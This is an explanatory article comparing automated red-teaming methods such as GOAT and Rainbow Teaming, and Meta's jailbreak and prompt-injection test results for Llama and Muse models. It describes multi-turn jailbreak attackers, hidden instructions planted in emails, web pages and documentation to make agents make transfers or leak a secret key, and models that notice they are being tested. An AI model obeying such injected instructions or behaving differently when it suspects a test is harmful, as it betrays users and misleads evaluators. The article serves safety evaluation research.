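Pavlova and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a violation. To show that multi-turn conversation and explicit reasoning raise the success rate under the same evaluation conditions, they used a single judge throughout. They chose an open model as the judge so that others could repeat the test. The comparison with Crescendo is therefore much more credible than the absolute percentages.

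A shared judge doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, though. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

E(ASR) = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*),

where *α* is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each model. They argue that the same can happen with two attack methods. GOAT relies heavily on fiction, while Crescendo often starts from a historical or educational premise, and a judge could find harmless replies of one kind more suspicious than the other. Human labels for a sample of replies from each method would show whether this affected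 the result.

### Why Rainbow Teaming's score is not comparable

Both Meta papers report results on JailbreakBench, apparently against Llama 2 7B in both cases. GOAT achieved 85% of the goals. Rainbow Teaming achieved 7% according to the benchmark's classifier and 41% according to Llama Guard. These results don't show that GOAT is twelve times, or even twice, as effective as Rainbow Teaming.

GOAT and Rainbow Teaming used different judges, and the choice of judge alone changed Rainbow Teaming's result by a factor of almost six. GOAT also had a helpful-only attacker, while Rainbow Teaming used Llama 2 70B to write its prompts. Samvelyan divided Rainbow Teaming's prompts evenly among the behaviours, giving each ten prompts and 40 responses, close to GOAT's maximum of 50. But GOAT could adjust each message after seeing the last reply, whereas Rainbow Teaming sampled four responses to the same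 prompt.

GOAT is probably better than Rainbow Teaming at this task, because it aims at a specified goal from the start, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming's search as undirected. To measure the difference, a researcher would have to give both methods the same attacker, target, judge and number of replies.

### Limits and outside implementations

Pavlova and colleagues limited conversations to five turns because Llama 2 7B's context window holds only 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). They applied the same limit to every target for fairness. If a target ran out of space sooner, they counted only its earlier replies, which may have lowered GOAT's success rate against Llama 2 7B. They expect higher success rates with longer conversations, and limited tests on models with larger context windows supported this.

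GOAT's success also depends largely on the attacker model. A safety-trained model such as Llama 2 70B is more likely to refuse to take part, and a weak one may have trouble following the long instructions. Attackers sometimes respond to their own strategy instead of carrying it out. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, uses GOAT as a baseline and runs every method with both a weaker and a stronger Mistral model as the attacker. It reports the two sets of results separately, which makes it easier to tell how much of a method's success comes from the attacker model.

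Developers outside Meta who use GOAT have to fill in the details themselves, because Pavlova and colleagues published short definitions of the techniques but withheld the full versions and example conversations to limit misuse. garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, includes a version of GOAT that by default uses a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters as the attacker and tests five goals chosen at random from JailbreakBench. A low score with these settings may mean that the target is robust, but it may equally mean that the attacker was too weak or the five goals were hard.

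garak also changes the procedure. An internal judge checks the replies during the conversation and stops it at the first apparent jailbreak, and a separate detector then makes the final decision. Stopping early saves calls to the target, and the second opinion should remove some false alarms. The developers recommend using different models as attacker, target and judge, because a model that fills several roles may miss successful attacks. Users can add their own techniques by supplying a name and a definition.

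Promptfoo's *GOAT Technique for Jailbreaking LLMs* describes another implementation, with the same three families of technique and a default limit of five turns. It can test both applications that store the conversation and models that must be sent the whole history with each message. LangWatch, which offers its own version, advises users to try Crescendo first and switch to GOAT if that fails. Its guide attributes the 97% success rate to tests on "frontier models", but the figure comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

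In the master's thesis *Multi-turn attacks for automated LLM red teaming*, Niayesh (2025) added new strategies to GOAT and implemented both the original and extended versions in PyRIT, the open-source red teaming framework that also contains Microsoft's Crescendo tool. Niayesh compared the two versions using several attackers and scoring models, and found promising improvements in most, but not all, set-ups.

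## How has Meta used the two methods, and did its models become harder to attack?

Finding attacks makes a model safer only if the developer can use them to fix it. Samvelyan and colleagues tested once, on Llama 2-chat 7B, whether attacks found by Rainbow Teaming could be used this way. Meta has since mentioned Rainbow Teaming in its account of training Llama 3, and GOAT in its accounts of testing Llama 4 and the Muse models. None of these accounts shows how much either method contributed on its own.

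### Training a model on its own archive

Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives of attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, containing 1,500 prompts in total. They set aside three archives for testing and used the other 12 for training. They had Llama 2-chat 70B, with a handwritten system prompt, generate a safe refusal to each training prompt, then fine-tuned the 7B model on the prompts and refusals.

| Measure | Before | After |
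|---|---|---|
| ASR on held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| ASR on held-out prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| ASR of PAIR on JailbreakBench behaviours | 14% | 0% |
| ASR of a new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Safety score from a reward model | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |

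A rate of 0.3% on 300 held-out prompts means about one attack still worked. But the held-out prompts closely resembled the training prompts. The same mutator had generated both sets to attack the model as it was before training, using the same risk categories and attack styles.

A new search is a harder test than the held-out prompts because it can adapt to the new model. The held-out test reuses prompts that worked best against the old model, while a new search looks for the prompts that draw the most harmful responses from the new one. The most harmful response that any prompt can draw is at least as harmful as the one an old prompt draws. After 2,000 iterations, the new search had found working prompts for 39% of the cells. Training therefore removed more than half of the weaknesses that this search could find, a substantial improvement but much smaller than the near-total one that the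 held-out prompts suggest.

PAIR's fall to zero is weak evidence that the training also helped against attacks from another method, because PAIR had rarely succeeded against Llama 2 even before the training. The 14% also seems to be 14 successful prompts divided by 100 behaviours, although in the main JailbreakBench experiment those prompts covered only 11 behaviours.

Samvelyan and colleagues do not report a false-refusal rate with these scores. Every training example paired an adversarial prompt with a refusal, so the model could have learned to refuse harmless requests that mention a risky topic or use an unusual style. The small drop in helpfulness makes widespread refusal unlikely, but that score comes from ordinary requests. JailbreakBench's harmless requests would have been a better check. The researchers attribute the drop in helpfulness to training on adversarial prompts alone and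 expect mixing in helpful examples to prevent it. They also expect further rounds of search and training to make the model more robust, but they ran only one.

### Llama 3

Meta later used Rainbow Teaming for models that it released. Its July 2024 technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, lists the method among several techniques for generating additional adversarial examples for safety training. The report does not compare versions trained with and without those examples, so it does not show how much the method helped.

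GOAT's results provide an indirect check on whether Meta's models became harder to attack. The July 2024 report covers the Llama 3.1 generation. Meta's small models became easier to attack with each release, as measured by GOAT's success rate in a single conversation. That rate was almost twice as high against Llama 3.1 8B as against Llama 2 7B.

The Rainbow Teaming data may still have been useful. Training on single prompts may do little to help a model resist five-turn attacks, and Llama 3.1 might have done worse without the data. Llama 2 had also refused too many harmless requests, and a successor that refuses fewer of them may let more harmful ones through. Dang and colleagues found low Rainbow Teaming scores on Llama 3.1 8B, but these are not evidence of improvement because they came from a weaker search.

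### Llama 4

Meta was using GOAT in its own testing by April 2025. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the announcement of its new models, Meta says that GOAT simulates conversations with "medium-skilled adversarial actors", increases test coverage and exposes vulnerabilities faster. GOAT covers known areas of risk while expert human testers look for new ones, as Pavlova and colleagues had proposed.

Meta says it also feeds data from its systematic testing back into post-training, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but doesn't specify whether that data includes GOAT's conversations. The announcement gives no GOAT success rate for Llama 4, no comparison with Llama 3 and no mention of Rainbow Teaming. Its refusal figures are for debated political and social topics, on which Llama 4 declined to answer less than 2% of the time, compared with 7% for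 Llama 3.3.

There is little outside evidence on whether Meta's models became harder to attack. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI models, lists 231 vulnerabilities and a risk of 42.9% for Llama 4 Maverick, and 290 vulnerabilities and a risk of 53.8% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Both pairs of numbers imply a total of about 539, so the percentage is probably the share of tests in a common set in which an attack worked. These ratings suggest that both models remained easy to jailbreak in 2025 or later. To show whether they were harder to attack than Llama 3, a tester would have to run the same attacks on both generations.

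### Muse Spark and a different multi-turn attacker

Meta's current models belong to the Muse family. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, describes automated red teaming in far more detail than the Llama 4 announcement. The main jailbreak test uses StrongREJECT v2, an internal benchmark of 202 harmful behaviours. Of these, 161 come from a public benchmark called StrongREJECT, and Meta wrote the other 41 with experienced red teamers. For each behaviour, the test goes through up to five stages and stops at the first success:

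1. The tester makes the request plainly.
2. The tester applies 23 published attack templates.
3. The tester tries 30 single prompts that use common strategies. A helpful-only version of Muse Spark writes half of them.
4. The tester tries 16 longer and more elaborate single prompts.
5. An attacker model holds conversations of up to five turns, and each new attempt builds on the failed ones.

Meta counts an attack as successful only if two judges agree. The first is the original StrongREJECT judge, which must give a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. When people reviewed responses above that threshold, they found that up to 30% were false positives. Meta therefore added a second judge, which scores the conversation against criteria written for the specific behaviour and must give at least 0.8. This standard is stricter than the single judge used in the GOAT experiments, so the two sets of success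 rates are not comparable.

After all five stages, the attacks had succeeded on 44.6% of the behaviours with Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4, 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are running totals that include every behaviour elicited at an earlier stage, although Meta's summary presents them as success rates under adaptive multi-turn attack. The last stage was still important, because Muse Spark had resisted the elaborate single prompts better than Claude Opus 4.6 and fell behind it only when the attacker could hold a conversation.

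The comparison somewhat favours the other companies' models, which still had the checks built into their providers' services after Meta had the optional safety filters switched off. Muse Spark ran without any outside safeguard.

Meta AI Thinking, the reasoning mode of the company's assistant, combines Muse Spark with a system prompt and defences against misuse. Despite these defences, the attacks initially succeeded on 63% of behaviours, well above the rate for the model alone. Meta traced most of the gap to the system prompt, which made the model more willing to comply with requests. Revising the prompt reduced the rate to 52%. In the Rainbow Teaming experiments, changes to a system prompt had also changed Llama 2's results by tens of percentage points.

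Muse Spark did much better against fixed attacks in a test limited to requests for help with cyberattacks. Meta applied 22 published templates to 600 such requests, and at least one template worked on 9.0% of them, compared with 31.7% to 59.0% for the three rival models. This test alone would not have revealed Muse Spark's weakness in conversation.

The fifth stage uses a different attacker from GOAT, one that Meta describes as inspired by *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025). Three of that paper's authors and four of the nine authors on the ICML version of GOAT also contributed to the Muse Spark report. Both attackers are helpful-only models that receive strategies collected from human red teamers and have five turns to reach a goal. The Muse Spark attacker also learns from one conversation to the next, whereas GOAT carries nothing over between its repeated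 conversations for the same goal.

Rainbow Teaming does not appear in the report's chapter on adversarial robustness. The third and fourth stages have a similar aim, since they involve trying a range of attack styles on every behaviour, but Meta describes no archive or evolutionary search.

Human red teamers from the company HandshakeAI also spent about 149 hours trying to jailbreak Meta AI Thinking, and nine of their 58 attempts succeeded. After Meta made changes, they retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, rewriting their prompts to get around the new defences, and only two of the 34 worked. This is a better test than replaying the old prompts, but it covers only weaknesses that Meta already knew about.

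### GOAT as a source of prompt injections

Meta does name GOAT in a separate set of tests for prompt injection. In this kind of attack, the user is honest, but someone else has hidden instructions in material an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. Meta's testing framework, SIREN, includes an attacker "adapted from GOAT" that writes the hidden instructions.

The conversation loop works much as before, but the attacker no longer speaks to the target as its user. The attacker receives a malicious goal, such as an unauthorised bank transfer, and writes text that the program inserts into the agent's data. The agent then continues the user's task. The attacker sees what the agent did and revises the text, for up to six turns.

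Meta ran this attacker on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as banking and travel booking. The attacker succeeded against Muse Spark on about 12% of first attempts and on a third of task pairs within five attempts. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 0.2% and 0.7%. Meta presented the result as a baseline for future products, because its assistant at the time gave the model much less access to outside tools.

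### Muse Spark 1.1

The next version, released in July 2026, did much better. The table compares the two versions using results from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Lower percentages are better.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT v2, all stages | 25.2 | 0.5 |
| AgentDojo, one attempt | 11.9 | 0.7 |
| AgentDojo, five attempts | 33.8 | 2.5 |
| Gray Swan's prompt injections, one attempt | 6.1 | 0.3 |
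| Gray Swan's prompt injections, 100 attempts | 66.6 | 23.8 |
| Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | 8.0 | 4.8 |

Muse Spark 1.0 scores 25.2% here and 44.6% in the April report. Meta attributes the drop to a revised judge that produces fewer false positives. The July description of the test also omits the stage with published templates. The improvement to 0.5%, or one behaviour in 202, is therefore from 25.2% rather than 44.6%. GPT-5.5 also scored 0.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.5%, although Meta's accompanying text ranks those two models in the opposite order.

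Meta used adversarial training to make the new version more resistant to jailbreaks, but does not say which attacks it used. If they came from the same attackers as the test, a low score might partly reflect training on similar attacks, as it did with the held-out archives for Llama 2. However, the multi-turn attacker adapts to the new model's replies, so this test is closer to a new search for attacks than to a replay of old prompts. The model also refused fewer harmless requests on OR-Bench than its predecessor, so its robustness did not come from refusing everything that looked suspicious.

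Tests by other companies also suggest that Meta's models became harder to attack. On FORTRESS, a private set of harmful requests that Scale AI runs, the average risk score fell from 20.2 to 12.3. The security company Gray Swan used its own prompt injections and found a large improvement at every number of attempts. In its tests, an attack on Muse Spark 1.1 hardly ever worked the first time, but at least one of 100 attacks succeeded against nearly a quarter of the targets.

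The remaining weakness was clearest in a new test of coding agents. Meta planted a secret key in the agent's workspace. Documentation that programmers' tools routinely read contained hidden instructions to leak the key. The test used 50 tasks from real software projects, and SIREN's attackers wrote the instructions. They succeeded against Muse Spark 1.1 on 24.2% of first attempts and within five attempts 68.2% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 1.5% and 8.3%. Meta deliberately left out the protective software that it recommends for real use, so these rates describe the model alone. No attack on Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in a simpler version of the test, which used short tasks written for the purpose.

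Some models also recognise that they are being tested, which can make them look safer than they are. On a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, about 10% of the reasoning traces from several versions of Muse Spark 1.1 mentioned that the scenario might be a safety test or that the request might not be genuine.

In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced a more capable series built on larger base models, and in November *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) announced the smaller Muse Ember. The July results cannot replace tests of these models, because the Llama results show that a newer model is not necessarily harder to attack.
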